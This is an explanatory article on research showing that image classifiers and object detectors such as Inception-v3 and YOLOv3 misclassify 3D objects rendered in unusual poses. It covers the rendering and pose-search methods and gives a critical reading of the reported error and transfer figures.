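# Rendered unusual 3D poses that make image classifiers and object detectors fail

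## How a pose test with rendered objects works

A pose test measures how well an image-recognition model handles a familiar object in an unfamiliar position. Researchers take a 3D computer model of an object such as a school bus, turn it onto its roof or tip it onto its nose, and render a picture of it for a neural network trained on photographs. Pose means the object's orientation and position relative to the camera. The canonical pose is the upright, familiar view that people usually photograph. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) noted in *Microsoft COCO* that a web image search for "bike" mostly returns bicycles in profile, unobstructed and near the centre of the frame. Few people photograph a bicycle from below, so a network trained on such pictures has few examples of that view. This over-representation of canonical poses is called pose bias.

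In the best-known test, reported in *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) put 3D models of 30 traffic-related objects into random poses and found that a standard network labelled a median of about 3% of those poses correctly. The meaning of such a figure depends on what the network outputs and how the images are produced.

### What a classifier and a detector output

An image classifier gives one label to a whole image. Most classifiers in pose tests were trained on a version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that used this version. It has 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training images, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). For each image, the classifier computes a number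 between zero and one for every category, and the 1,000 numbers add up to one. The category with the highest number becomes the label, and that number is the classifier's confidence. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images the classifier labels correctly.

The 1,000 numbers must add up to one, so the classifier cannot return "none of these". It gives a bus seen from below some label, even if only with low confidence. A random guess would be right once in a thousand times, so 3% accuracy is very poor but well above chance.

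ImageNet's categories are also narrow. It has separate labels for school bus, minibus, minivan and police van, and under strict scoring, labeling a school bus "minibus" is as wrong as labeling it "safety pin". Experimenters can use looser scoring. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) photographed a 3D-printed turtle and accepted any of ImageNet's five turtle categories as correct.

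A detector has a harder job than a classifier because it must draw a box around each object in an image and label each box. The usual training set is MS COCO (Common Objects in Context), for which Lin and colleagues planned 91 categories and released 80. Its labels are everyday words such as "dog", while ImageNet uses more specific ones such as "German shepherd". To avoid neatly composed pictures, the team also searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which return more cluttered scenes. These scenes show objects from a wider range of views, but the cars in them are presumably still upright.

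YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), the detector in the 2018 experiment, divides the image into three grids of different fineness and predicts three boxes at every grid cell. Each box has 85 numbers: four for its position and size, one "objectness" score for whether it holds an object, and 80 category scores. The category scores are independent of each other, so they need not add up to one. At a common image size, this produces 10,647 boxes per image, according to *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacking detectors. Nearly all of these boxes are useless, and two filters remove them.

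- **The confidence threshold** discards every box whose score falls below a preset value. Alcorn and colleagues set it at 0.5.
- **Duplicate removal**, or non-maximum suppression, deals with the many boxes that land on the same object. The program keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same category that overlap it too much, and repeats the process with the next-best box that remains.

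Intersection over union measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 30 pixels, they share 7,000 pixels and cover 13,000, so their overlap is 0.54. This is above the limit of 0.4 that Alcorn and colleagues set, so the detector removes the lower-scoring box. With an offset of 50 pixels, the overlap is 0.33 and both boxes stay.

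A detection usually counts as correct if its label is right and its box overlaps the hand-drawn one by at least 0.5. Alcorn and colleagues scored only the labels. Unlike a classifier, a detector can return nothing, which happens when no box reaches the confidence threshold the experimenter sets. A detector's failure rate on odd poses therefore depends partly on that threshold.

### From a mesh to a picture

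A 3D model of an object begins as a mesh, a surface made of flat triangles. Each corner of a triangle, called a vertex, has three coordinates. The mobile phone in Alcorn and colleagues' set has 502 triangles and the school bus has 6,244. The software wraps a flat picture, called a texture, around the mesh like a label around a tin. For a school bus, the texture supplies the yellow paint, the lettering and often the windows.

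A renderer is a program that computes an image from the mesh, the texture, a background, a camera and some lights. For each pixel, it finds the triangle nearest to the camera in that direction, looks up the texture's colour at that spot, and brightens or darkens it according to the lights. Ambient light brightens every surface equally, while directional light mainly brightens the surfaces that face it. The output, called a render, is a grid of coloured pixels, which a classifier processes as it would a photograph.

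### Six numbers for a pose

A rigid object's 6D pose consists of six numbers that describe its position and orientation. Three are coordinates for its left-right, up-down and near-far position, and the other three are rotation angles. Yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, as when a car turns at a junction. Pitch tilts its nose up or down about the side-to-side axis, and roll turns it about the front-to-back axis, as when a car tips onto its side.

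To apply a pose, the software moves every vertex of the mesh by the same rule. If v is the original vertex and v′ the new one, then

$$v' = T + R_y R_p R_r\, v$$

where R_r, R_p and R_y are 3 × 3 matrices for roll, pitch and yaw, and T is the list of three shifts. The matrix nearest to v acts first, so the object rolls, then pitches, then yaws, and only then moves to its place. For a roll by an angle θ the matrix is

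$$R_r = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta & 0 \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

For example, a bus 2 metres wide, 3 high and 10 long has its centre at (0, 0, 0) and its front facing the viewer. The x axis runs to the right of the picture, y upwards and z towards the viewer, so the upper-right front corner of the roof is v = (1, 1.5, 5). For a roll of 90°, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the matrix turns any point (x, y, z) into (−y, x, z), and the corner moves to (−1.5, 1, 5). Moving the bus 20 metres away from a camera at the origin, with T = (0, 0, −20), then puts the corner at v′ = (−1.5, 1, −15).

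The renderer then applies perspective by dividing the sideways and upward coordinates by the distance, here 15, which puts the corner at (−0.10, 0.07) in the picture. Without the roll, it would have appeared at (0.07, 0.10). The renderer does the same arithmetic for the remaining vertices, so the whole bus appears on its side, with the roof facing left.

The order of the turns matters. A yaw of 90° turns (x, y, z) into (z, y, −x). If the bus rolls and then yaws, it lies on its side across the picture with its roof towards the camera, but if it yaws and then rolls, it stands on its rear with its front in the air. Shifting before rotating would be worse, because a 90° yaw would swing a bus 20 metres away around the camera and out of the picture.

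The example also includes two kinds of rotation. The roll alone was an in-plane rotation, which kept the front of the bus in view but turned it within the picture, like a turned print. The roll followed by a yaw was an out-of-plane rotation, which brought the roof into view and hid the front. Large angles do not guarantee a strange view, because a roll, a pitch and a yaw of 180° each, applied one after the other, return the bus to its starting pose.

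### Turning the object or moving the camera

The formula depends only on the relation between camera and object, so moving the camera can produce the same view as moving the object. Instead of rolling the bus by 90°, a photographer could stand 20 metres in front of the upright bus and roll the camera by 90° the other way. Measured from the camera, the roof corner is again at (−1.5, 1, −15). For any rotation R and shift T of the object, a camera at −R⁻¹T with orientation R⁻¹ gives the identical view of the object at rest.

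Rotating an object leaves the lighting and background fixed, so the image can differ from one made by moving the camera. In Alcorn and colleagues' scenes, the directional light always pointed straight down. It lit the underside of an overturned bus, whereas a camera moving around an upright bus would have found the roof lit in every view. With a real street in the background, rolling the bus shows an accident on a level road, while rolling the camera shows normal traffic with the whole scene tilted. A network that has learned which way the ground usually lies could respond differently to the two. Against a plain background with only ambient light, the two images match pixel for pixel.

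### What rendering offers and what it costs

In a render, a tester can change only the six numbers that define an object's pose and keep the mesh, texture and lights fixed. If the label then changes from "school bus" to something else, the cause is the change of pose, including what comes with it, such as newly visible surfaces and different shading. Photographs of overturned buses also differ in the bus, the weather and the lens, and may include other objects such as a fire engine, so any of these could explain a classifier's error.

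The background needs the same care, since classifiers can sometimes label an image correctly from the background alone, even with the object removed. Alcorn and colleagues therefore used a plain background in the average pixel colour of ImageNet's photographs.

Rendering also takes little compute, and the correct label for every image is already known. Researchers can draw the six numbers that define a pose at random thousands of times, or have a program search for values that produce an error. A pose that makes a given model return a wrong label is called an adversarial pose, whichever way they found it. Random sampling estimates how often a model fails over a chosen range of poses, while a search shows how badly it can fail within that range.

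A wrong label could stem from the rendering rather than the pose, because renders differ from photographs. Surfaces may look too clean, shadows may be missing, and a bus floating in flat grey is unlike anything in ImageNet. The basic safeguard is to render the same objects in their canonical poses first and confirm that the model labels them correctly. Even then, the unusual pose and the artificial look could compound each other, and only tests on photographs can show whether failures on renders predict failures on photographs.

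### Earlier work on shifts, rotations and textures

Researchers knew before these tests that small movements of a flat image could change a network's output. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated ImageNet photographs by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width or height. Their formula has the same form as the one above, but with one angle and two shifts instead of six numbers. Top-1 accuracy was 76% on the unaltered photographs and 63% after a random rotation and shift. It fell to 31% when the team tried all 775 combinations on a grid and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly every time. The network and the range of movements were the same in both cases, so the drop from 63% to 31% comes entirely from the scoring method.

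*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) found that shifting or rescaling an image by one pixel could change the top label up to 30% of the time. The rate was close to zero for photographs that resembled the training images and high for those that did not, which is early evidence that bias in the training data contributes to these failures. Later networks are less sensitive to small shifts. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that a random one-pixel shift changed the label of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, in 2.4% of cases.

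A pose test changes only the view of a 3D object and leaves its surface alone. Athalye and colleagues instead optimised an object's texture so that a classifier would give it a chosen wrong label from almost any angle. Inception-v3 labelled their printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. A pose test can also show views that Engstrom and colleagues could not produce from flat images, since rotating a photograph of a bus cannot reveal its underside.

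Athalye and colleagues also rendered their ten objects with the original textures, at any rotation, and Inception-v3 labelled 68.8% of those renders correctly on average. A year later, Alcorn and colleagues used the same network design and found a median of about 3% correct. The choice of objects and distances probably accounts for much of that gap. The ten objects included a baseball, an orange and a barrel, which each look much the same from many sides, and the camera stayed within a narrow range of distances.

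## Thirty traffic objects in random poses: the 2018–19 experiment by Alcorn and colleagues

Alcorn and colleagues at Auburn University and Adobe let an object take any orientation, almost any position in the picture and a wide range of distances. They posted the work in 2018 and presented it at a computer vision conference in June 2019.

### Thirty models and one classifier

The team bought about a hundred 3D models from online marketplaces because most models in free public collections lacked high-quality textures. They kept 30, each matching an ImageNet category that fits in a street scene. Most are vehicles, such as a golf cart and a trailer truck. The others include a traffic light, an umbrella, a German shepherd and a pair of jeans.

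A 3D model stayed in the set only if its renders could pass for photographs and if Inception-v3, the Google classifier under test, recognised it with high confidence. The second condition favoured the classifier because it limited the experiment to objects that the classifier could already recognise in an ordinary view.

To check the quality of the renders, the team rendered each object upright and centred, from 12 sides (one every 30° of yaw) and at distances of 4, 6 and 8 units. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these 1,080 renders correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet's test photographs. Distance made little difference, with accuracy of 84.2% at 4 units and 81.1% at 8, according to Alcorn and colleagues' supplementary materials. The check used a white background and a different renderer from the main experiment, so it isn't a perfect control, but it makes poor render quality an unlikely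 cause of the errors in that experiment.

For the main experiment the team drew all six pose numbers at random:

- **Rotation.** Yaw, pitch and roll each took any value from 0 to 360°, with equal probability.
- **Depth.** The object's centre lay anywhere from −28 to 0 on the axis towards the camera, again with equal probability.
- **Position in the picture.** The centre could fall anywhere inside the frame. At a distance d from the camera, this allows sideways and vertical shifts of up to s = d · tan(8.213°), because the camera's angle of view is twice 8.213°.

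The renders used the plain grey background described earlier. The team sampled one million poses per object under each of bright lighting (directional intensity 1.2, ambient intensity 1.6), medium lighting (0.4 and 1.0) and dark lighting (0.2 and 0.5). This produced three million renders per object and 90 million in total.

### How often the classifier was right

Inception-v3 correctly labelled a median of 3.09% of the renders per object, the midpoint between the jeans at 2.71% and the school bus at 3.48%. The jeep scored 0.29% and the umbrella 49.88%, and the mean over all 30 objects works out at 7.1%.

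The low scores belong mostly to vehicles. The motor scooter scored 20.49%, but the other 18 vehicles had a median of about 1.7%, and none scored above 5.2%. The 11 objects that are not vehicles had a median of 9.6%. A set with more umbrellas and street signs would therefore have produced a higher overall score.

Strict scoring probably accounts for part of the gap. Eight objects scored below 1%: the jeep, moving van, beach wagon, minivan, minibus, pickup, tow truck and police van. ImageNet has other labels similar to each of these vehicles, but few similar to an umbrella.

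The wrong answers varied widely, though. Across the 30 objects, 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels appeared at least once, and 132 appeared for every object. These counts are less dramatic than they sound, because a label had to appear only once in millions of renders to be included. But even among errors with a confidence of at least 0.7, there were 797 labels, with a median of 240 different wrong labels per object, which is too many to come only from confusion between types of van.

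Inception-v3 was usually less confident when it was wrong, with a typical confidence of 0.21 for wrong labels and 0.41 for correct ones. A system that ignored low-confidence answers would therefore have avoided many of the errors, but not all. The high-confidence errors were spread almost evenly over every angle and position, while the correct answers clustered around certain angles and close to the camera.

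Accuracy varied with lighting but was low in all three settings. For each object, the team took the largest difference in accuracy between settings. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points, which is large relative to the median accuracy of 3.09%. The wrong labels also overlapped across settings. The team listed the 50 most frequent labels for each object under each setting, then divided the number of labels common to all three lists by the number that appeared on any of them. The median was 47.1%, which corresponds to about 32 shared labels out of 68. Many of the errors were therefore associated with the pose rather than with a particular lighting setting.

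The team also ran the same random sampling on three soccer balls, a volleyball and a ping-pong ball. Inception-v3 misclassified only 4%, 4% and 5% of the soccer-ball renders. It misclassified 47% of the volleyball renders and 48% of the ping-pong ones, but its wrong labels were often reasonable, such as "golf ball". A soccer ball looks much the same from every side, so turning it produces no unfamiliar view. The low error rates on soccer balls support the idea that unfamiliar views caused most of the failures on vehicles, although the balls' bold black-and-white pattern may also make them unusually easy to recognise.

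### Changing one number at a time

Besides the overall failure rate from random sampling, the team measured how far an object must move before it loses a correct label. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. They then redrew one of the six numbers 100 times from its full range while holding the other five fixed, and recorded how often the label became wrong and the smallest change that produced an error.

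| Number changed | New values that gave a wrong label | Smallest change that gave a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Up–down position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% in the area of the object's bounding box |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

Each entry is a median of medians. For example, each of the school bus's 100 starting poses has its own smallest harmful change in pitch, and the median of those 100 values represents the bus. The other 29 objects get a value in the same way, and the median of the 30 values is 8.02°. So for half of the objects, a pitch change of about 8° or less was harmful for at least half of the starting poses. Taking medians twice keeps a few very robust objects or very fragile poses from dominating the result.

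The middle column includes large changes in pose, because the new values came from the full range. The 83% for pitch, for example, includes poses in which the object is upside down. Changing yaw caused fewer failures than changing pitch or roll, as pose bias would predict, because people photograph cars from the front, the side and the back, but nearly always with the wheels on the ground.

The right-hand column does concern small changes, and its values for the angles are, if anything, too high. With 100 random angles on a circle, the one closest to the starting angle is on average nearly 2° away. A smaller turn might have been enough, but the test was unlikely to find it.

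But the starting poses were random ones that the classifier got right, and many may already have been close to failure. The 8.02° figure therefore doesn't mean that tipping an upright, centred bus by 8° would usually make Inception-v3 misclassify it. Engstrom and colleagues found a smaller drop in accuracy when they turned and shifted ordinary photographs, which suggests that classifiers tolerate larger changes to familiar views.

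The 5.4% figure for depth should be read loosely. The raw change behind it is 0.77 units, but an object 6 units from the camera that moves back that far loses about a fifth of its area in the picture. The loss is 5.4% only if the object is about 27 units away, where correct answers were rare, or so close that the edges of the frame cut it off.

### Searching for a chosen wrong label

The team also tried to steer the classifier towards a particular wrong answer, for example by finding a pose in which it labels a fire engine "school bus". They wrote the task as

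$$w^* = \arg\max_w f_t(R(w;\phi))$$

Here w is the list of pose numbers, and φ stands for everything that stays fixed, such as the mesh, textures and lights. The renderer R turns w and φ into an image, and f_t is the classifier's probability for the target label t. The solution w* is the pose that maximises this probability. In practice the programs minimised the loss L = −log f_t, which falls as the probability rises.

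The search cannot change a fire engine's color to yellow, for example, so it may be unable to produce some labels for a given object. For each object, the team therefore targeted the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often in the random sampling. They ran 50 trials for every pair of object and target with each of three methods.

**Depth-constrained random search** builds on the observation that an object's distance strongly affects its label. The program tries 10 random combinations of the other five numbers at each of 30 evenly spaced depths, for a total of 300 renders. It then samples new random poses for 100 iterations between the two depths that gave the target its highest probabilities. The other two methods also started from the best pose found in such a first pass.

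**Gradient descent with finite differences** works out which way to move by trying small steps. For each pose number w_i, the program renders the object with the number slightly raised and slightly lowered, and compares the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}, \qquad h = 0.001$$

It then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − 0.001 · ∇L, and repeats this 100 times. Suppose raising the object's depth coordinate gives the target a probability of 0.2010, while lowering it gives 0.2000. The losses are 1.6044 and 1.6094, so the slope is about −5, and the program raises the coordinate by about 0.005.

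The program stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, because 0° and 360° are the same orientation but far apart as numbers. It therefore adjusts nine numbers instead of six.

**Gradient descent through a differentiable renderer** uses calculus instead of trial steps. If every operation from the pose to the label has a derivative, a program can calculate all the slopes in a single backward pass, as in neural network training. An ordinary renderer doesn't provide usable slopes because each pixel shows only the nearest triangle. When the object moves slightly, the pixel either keeps showing the same triangle or switches abruptly to another. The differentiable renderer interpolates across the switch, which makes the slopes usable but approximate, and the image somewhat cruder.

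Finite differences did best, reaching the target label in a median of 92% of trials, with a median target probability of 0.41. Depth-constrained random search reached it in 78% of trials, with a probability of 0.29, and the differentiable renderer in only 32%, with 0.22. The differentiable renderer, the most sophisticated method, came last because its slopes were noisy, and the probability of a label rises and falls so irregularly with pose that a search following a bad slope can easily get stuck.

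The team tried to improve the method. Splitting the object's rotation into a chain of 50 adjustable rotations helped, and they kept that change. In a trial on two objects, using six cameras at once lowered the success rate from 44% to 23% for the bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for the tiger cat.

The three hit rates rank the methods only roughly. The differentiable renderer produced different images from the main renderer. The team had to subdivide the meshes for it beforehand and tuned its lighting by hand to look similar. The target labels came from random sampling in the main renderer, so some may have been harder to reach in the differentiable one. The two methods that shared a renderer also used different numbers of renders per step. By the formula above, a finite-difference step over nine numbers takes 18 renders, while a random search step takes one. The 78% for random search is arguably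 more informative than the ranking, because it means that a few hundred random guesses were usually enough to hit one of these common wrong labels on purpose.

### What "97% of pose space" measures

According to the paper's abstract, classifiers fail on "97% of their pose space", and this version of the result spread. Alcorn and colleagues got the figure by subtracting the median of 3.09% from 100%, and labelled it "Median Misclassification Rate" in their slides. Kunz (2019), in *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, a summary on Adobe's research site, also gave the median but described the 97% as a share of poses "overall". The share of all 90 million renders that were misclassified is about 93%, because the umbrella and a few other objects were recognized much more often than the median. Gizmodo wrongly reported the 97% as the error rate for objects whose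 positions were "slightly altered", when the random poses included every orientation and a wide range of distances.

A subtler problem is that any percentage of "pose space" depends on how much weight each part of the space gets, and the experiment's sampling heavily weighted distant objects.

#### Distance and framing

For the differentiable renderer, the team placed the camera at 16 on the depth axis and let the object range from −14 to 14, so it was between 2 and 30 units away. The distances were probably the same in the main renderer, because its range was also 28 units long and the team matched the two set-ups closely. Perspective makes an object at 30 units appear 15 times smaller in width, and 225 times smaller in area, than at 2 units.

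An object that exactly fills the width of the frame at 4 units takes up a quarter of the width at 16 units, or about 75 of the 299 pixels across an Inception-v3 input image. At 30 units it takes up 40 pixels. Half of the random poses lay beyond 16 units, twice the greatest distance in the upright check, and only one in seven fell within the check's range of 4 to 8 units.

Random placement also pushed objects partly out of the picture, because only the centre had to stay inside the frame. If an object is as tall as it is wide, the edge cuts off part of it in 75% of placements when it takes up half the frame's width, and in 44% when it takes up a quarter. No objects were cropped in the upright check, so the fall from 83% to 3% combines the effects of rotation, size and cropping.

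Object size also affected classifiers in other tests. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports that only 0.39% of ImageNet images were misclassified by every model at every one of many zoom settings. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) shrank upright objects, and the accuracy of most of their networks fell severely. When they combined shrinking with rotation, the chance of a correct label was roughly the product of the chances under each change alone. A long depth range would therefore lower accuracy further than rotation alone.

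The soccer balls were randomly sampled in the same way, with the same distances and cropping, yet Inception-v3 labelled about 95% of their renders correctly. This suggests that small size and cut-off edges alone do not make the classifier fail, at least for an object with a bold pattern.

The band between 4 and 8 units holds one seventh of the samples. Even if every correct answer for the median object came from that band, accuracy within it would be only 7 × 3.09%, or 21.6%. The true figure must be lower, because some correct answers surely came from other distances. So if the two renderers used the same distances, Inception-v3 got at least 78% of random poses wrong at distances where it labelled 83% of upright, centred objects correctly.

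#### Uneven sampling of orientations

Drawing yaw, pitch and roll evenly from 0 to 360° samples some orientations more densely than others. LaValle (2020), in *Using the Correct Measure*, explains that an even measure must give a set of orientations the same weight however the whole set is rotated, and that weighting all values of the three angles equally fails this test. Similarly, points picked on a globe by drawing latitude and longitude at random crowd together near the poles, because the circles of latitude there are short. The blog post *Uniformly sampled 3D rotation matrices* illustrates this effect for rotations.

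In the team's formula, pitch is the middle rotation, and the even measure weights it by the absolute value of its cosine:

$$d\mu \propto |\cos\theta_p| \; d\theta_y \, d\theta_p \, d\theta_r$$

The experiment included too many poses in which a bus stands nearly on its nose or tail. Even sampling would draw each pitch in proportion to its cosine, which is zero at ±90°. A third of the experiment's random buses pointed within 30° of straight up or down, compared with 13% under even sampling.

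Correcting for the uneven sampling of orientations cannot change the main result much. Sampling orientations uniformly gives pitch a density of |cos θ_p|/4, while the experiment used 1/(2π). The ratio of the two is (π/2)|cos θ_p|, which is at most 1.57. Re-weighting the poses could therefore raise the median from 3.09% to at most 4.9%, and only if every correct answer had come at a pitch of exactly 0° or 180°. Even with the maximum corrections for both pitch and distance, the classifier would have been right only 34% of the time for random orientations at distances between 4 and 8 units.

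#### Views that hide the object

No classifier could have scored perfectly, because some poses hide the features that identify an object. A jeep seen from below could be almost any car, as Abbas and Deny point out, and a hammerhead shark whose head is out of sight looks like other sharks. Among the 30 traffic objects, a phone seen edge-on is a thin dark strip, and a distant van seen from underneath shows little that would distinguish a "minivan" from a "police van".

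Alcorn and colleagues argued that odd poses of known objects should receive the correct label, since the objects belong to known categories. In their discussion, though, they called classifying an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task". They did not measure how many of the random renders a person could name, so the 97% can't be compared with human performance. It includes an unknown share of pictures that nobody could label from the image alone.

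### Failures that do not depend on the percentage

The sensitivity test avoids most of these difficulties. It started from poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly, so the object was large and visible enough to identify. Turning the object another 8° or 10° rarely hides the features that made it recognisable. If the label then changes, missing information in the image is unlikely to be the cause.

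The team also drew a map for 15 four-wheeled vehicles. They kept each vehicle in the centre of the picture, at a yaw of 45° and a depth of −3, and varied only pitch and roll. If the camera distances above are right, the vehicles were 5 units away, well within the range of the upright check. The team reports that Inception-v3 misclassified all 15 vehicles in 83% of the sampled poses. This percentage appears to refer to the map, because the vehicles shared the same set of poses only there. If so, neither small size nor an off-centre position could explain the errors.

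People can also easily recognise the objects in many of the failures. Anh Nguyen, a co-author of the paper, described two kinds of failure to Gizmodo. In one, a fire engine turns slightly and the classifier calls it a "school bus" with near-certain confidence. In the other, a taxi appears in a pose absent from the training set and the classifier calls it a forklift, though people can still recognise it. The first kind suggests that the classifier is unstable even close to views it handles well. The second fits the pose bias explanation, and the team found no similar pictures among ImageNet's photographs of the same categories.

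The experiment tested only networks available in 2018. Most of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified also caused errors in AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the detector YOLOv3, but those networks had training sets of similar or smaller size. Some later systems do far better on rotated objects. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people when choosing between two labels for each image, which is much easier than choosing among 1,000.

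## Do the same poses fool other models? From Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 and YOLOv3

All of these failures come from Inception-v3, so a quirk of its design could have caused them. To test this, Alcorn and colleagues ran renders that Inception-v3 had mislabelled through three other networks: the classifiers AlexNet (2012) and ResNet-50 (2015), and the detector YOLOv3. An error transfers when another model also gets the same image wrong.

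### AlexNet and ResNet-50

For each of the 30 objects, the team drew 1,350 failing poses from the random samples. Per object, AlexNet mislabelled a median of 99.9% of these poses and ResNet-50 a median of 99.4%.

The paper and its supplement describe the choice of poses differently. According to the main text, the team used only poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with at least 0.9 confidence. According to the supplement's account of the YOLOv3 test, any pose that Inception-v3 misclassified qualified. The team may have used the same batch throughout, since the supplement also mentions 1,350 errors per object with the 0.9 cut-off in a separate training experiment. The difference matters because Inception-v3's typical confidence in a wrong label was 0.21, so errors at 0.9 were unusual. The abstract gives the transfer rates for "the poses misclassified by Inception-v3" without mentioning confidence.

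The wrong labels mostly differed between networks. Only 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's had the same label as Inception-v3's. Both shares are far above one in a thousand, but chance matches can also be more frequent than that because some labels recur often for a given object. For example, if two networks each independently label an object "safety pin" in 40% of images, they will both give that label in 16% of images. Shuffling Inception-v3's wrong labels among renders of the same object and counting the remaining matches would give a better baseline. The team didn't report one, so it is unclear how much of the 27.7% reflects a shared response to particular poses.

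Alcorn and colleagues offered two explanations for the shared failures. The ImageNet photographs used to train all three classifiers have a pose bias, and the classifiers are fragile even near familiar poses. Their evidence for pose bias was the lack of similar training photographs. For a random selection of failing renders, they retrieved the five nearest of about 1,300 photographs in the object's category. But they measured similarity with AlexNet's internal features, and a network that mislabels an overturned bus may not place it near a photograph of another overturned bus, so the search could have missed similar photographs.

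### YOLOv3 on 13 of the objects

YOLOv3 uses COCO's 80 labels, so the team had to convert the objects' ImageNet labels to COCO ones. A beach wagon and a police van, for example, both became "car". Coarser labels like this generally help the detector. Some of the matches are loose. YOLOv3 was counted as correct if it labelled an empty pair of jeans "person", and it had to label the street sign "stop sign".

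The team kept only objects that had a COCO counterpart and that YOLOv3 labelled correctly in more than 70% of 36 upright views, the same views they had used to check Inception-v3. This left 13 of the 30 objects. Four of the excluded objects, the backpack, mobile phone, traffic light and parking meter, do have COCO categories, so they presumably failed the 70% test.

On the upright views of the 13 objects, YOLOv3 was right 93.80% of the time. Alcorn and colleagues called it "substantially more accurate" than Inception-v3, which scored 83.2%. But that score covers all 30 objects and is based on finer labels.

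The team then ran YOLOv3 on two sets of random poses. The first set had 30 poses per object that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.9, and YOLOv3 was right on 81.03% of them. The second set had the 1,350 failing poses per object, and YOLOv3 was right on 24.50% of them. The remaining 75.5% is the paper's transfer figure.

| Object | COCO label | Upright views | Poses Inception-v3 got right | Poses Inception-v3 got wrong |
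|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | bus | 100% | 60% | 0.30% |
| Moving van | truck | 100% | 80% | 1.11% |
| Trailer truck | truck | 100% | 73% | 1.93% |
| Police van | car | 100% | 83% | 4.07% |
| Tiger cat | cat | 72% | 83% | 13.41% |
| Park bench | bench | 86% | 73% | 15.63% |
| Beach wagon | car | 94% | 100% | 17.19% |
| Street sign | stop sign | 86% | 87% | 25.04% |
| Motor scooter | motorcycle | 100% | 60% | 28.44% |
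| German shepherd | dog | 89% | 93% | 30.07% |
| Bald eagle | bird | 94% | 80% | 44.22% |
| Umbrella | umbrella | 97% | 83% | 67.19% |
| Jeans | person | 100% | 97% | 69.85% |

*YOLOv3's accuracy on each object.*

The umbrella and the jeans pull up the 24.50% mean; the median object scored 17.19%. YOLOv3 recognised the school bus in every upright view but in only 4 of the 1,350 failing poses. The six vehicles averaged 8.8% on the failing poses and the other seven objects 37.9%, a split similar to the one in Inception-v3's results. The jeans are an exception, because Inception-v3 labelled only 2.71% of their random poses correctly, while YOLOv3 returned "person" for most of the poses that Inception-v3 missed. Most of those errors therefore did not transfer, at least under this generous translation of labels.

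The team scored only the labels, so a detection could count as correct even if its box lay mostly on empty background. Applying the usual overlap rule could only have lowered YOLOv3's accuracy. The supplement describes accuracy as the number of correct labels divided by the number of boxes, but its table divides by the number of images, so images with no box appear to count as errors. If so, the 75.5% combines objects that YOLOv3 missed with objects that it found but mislabelled. The difference can matter in practice, because a car could still brake for an overturned bus labelled "truck", but not for one that its detector misses.

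### How much of the failure is transfer

Two networks that each fail on 97% of random poses will share most of their failures even if their errors are unrelated. In that case the second network would fail on 97% of the first one's failures, and also on 97% of its successes. A high error rate on the first network's failures is therefore not evidence of transfer by itself. A fair measure compares two error rates on images from the same pool:

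$$P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ succeeds})$$

If the two are equal, knowing that a pose fooled model A doesn't help predict whether it will fool model B. The larger the gap, the more the models fail on the same poses.

The standard pre-trained AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses chosen because they fooled Inception-v3. Elsewhere in the paper, Alcorn and colleagues report that it also misclassified a median of 99.67% of random poses of the same 30 objects, so almost any collection of random poses would have given AlexNet a similar error rate.

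Comparing 99.9% with 99.67% has a weakness too, because about 97% of random poses are themselves Inception-v3 failures. The two groups largely overlap, so their error rates would be close even if the two networks always failed together. To find AlexNet's error rate on the poses that Inception-v3 got right, the overall rate can be split into two parts, using Inception-v3's median accuracy of 3.09%:

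$$0.9967 = 0.9691 \times 0.999 + 0.0309 \times x$$

This gives x ≈ 0.92, so AlexNet would fail on about 92% of the poses that Inception-v3 got right and 99.9% of those it got wrong. The estimate is rough, because medians over objects do not combine exactly this way and the 1,350 poses may not be typical errors. It suggests some overlap between the poses that the two networks get wrong, but AlexNet does too poorly on these renders for the test to show much.

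How well the poses transfer to ResNet-50 depends heavily on its error rate on random poses, which the paper doesn't give. If ResNet-50 failed on 99.3% of random poses, the same calculation would put its error rate at about 96% on the poses Inception-v3 labelled correctly, which would mean little transfer. If it failed on 96.9% of random poses, as Inception-v3 did, its error rate on those correctly labelled poses would be only about 19%, and the transfer would be strong. The 99.4% in the abstract fits both cases. The team could have settled this by running ResNet-50 on a few thousand poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly.

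YOLOv3 was tested both on poses that Inception-v3 got right and on poses it got wrong. It failed on 19% of the poses Inception-v3 got right and 75.5% of those it got wrong, a gap of 56.5 percentage points. Between the two groups, its error rate rose from zero to 83% for the beach wagon and from 17% to 33% for the umbrella. This comparison is much better evidence of transfer than the 99.9% figure, although the abstract gives the higher figures first.

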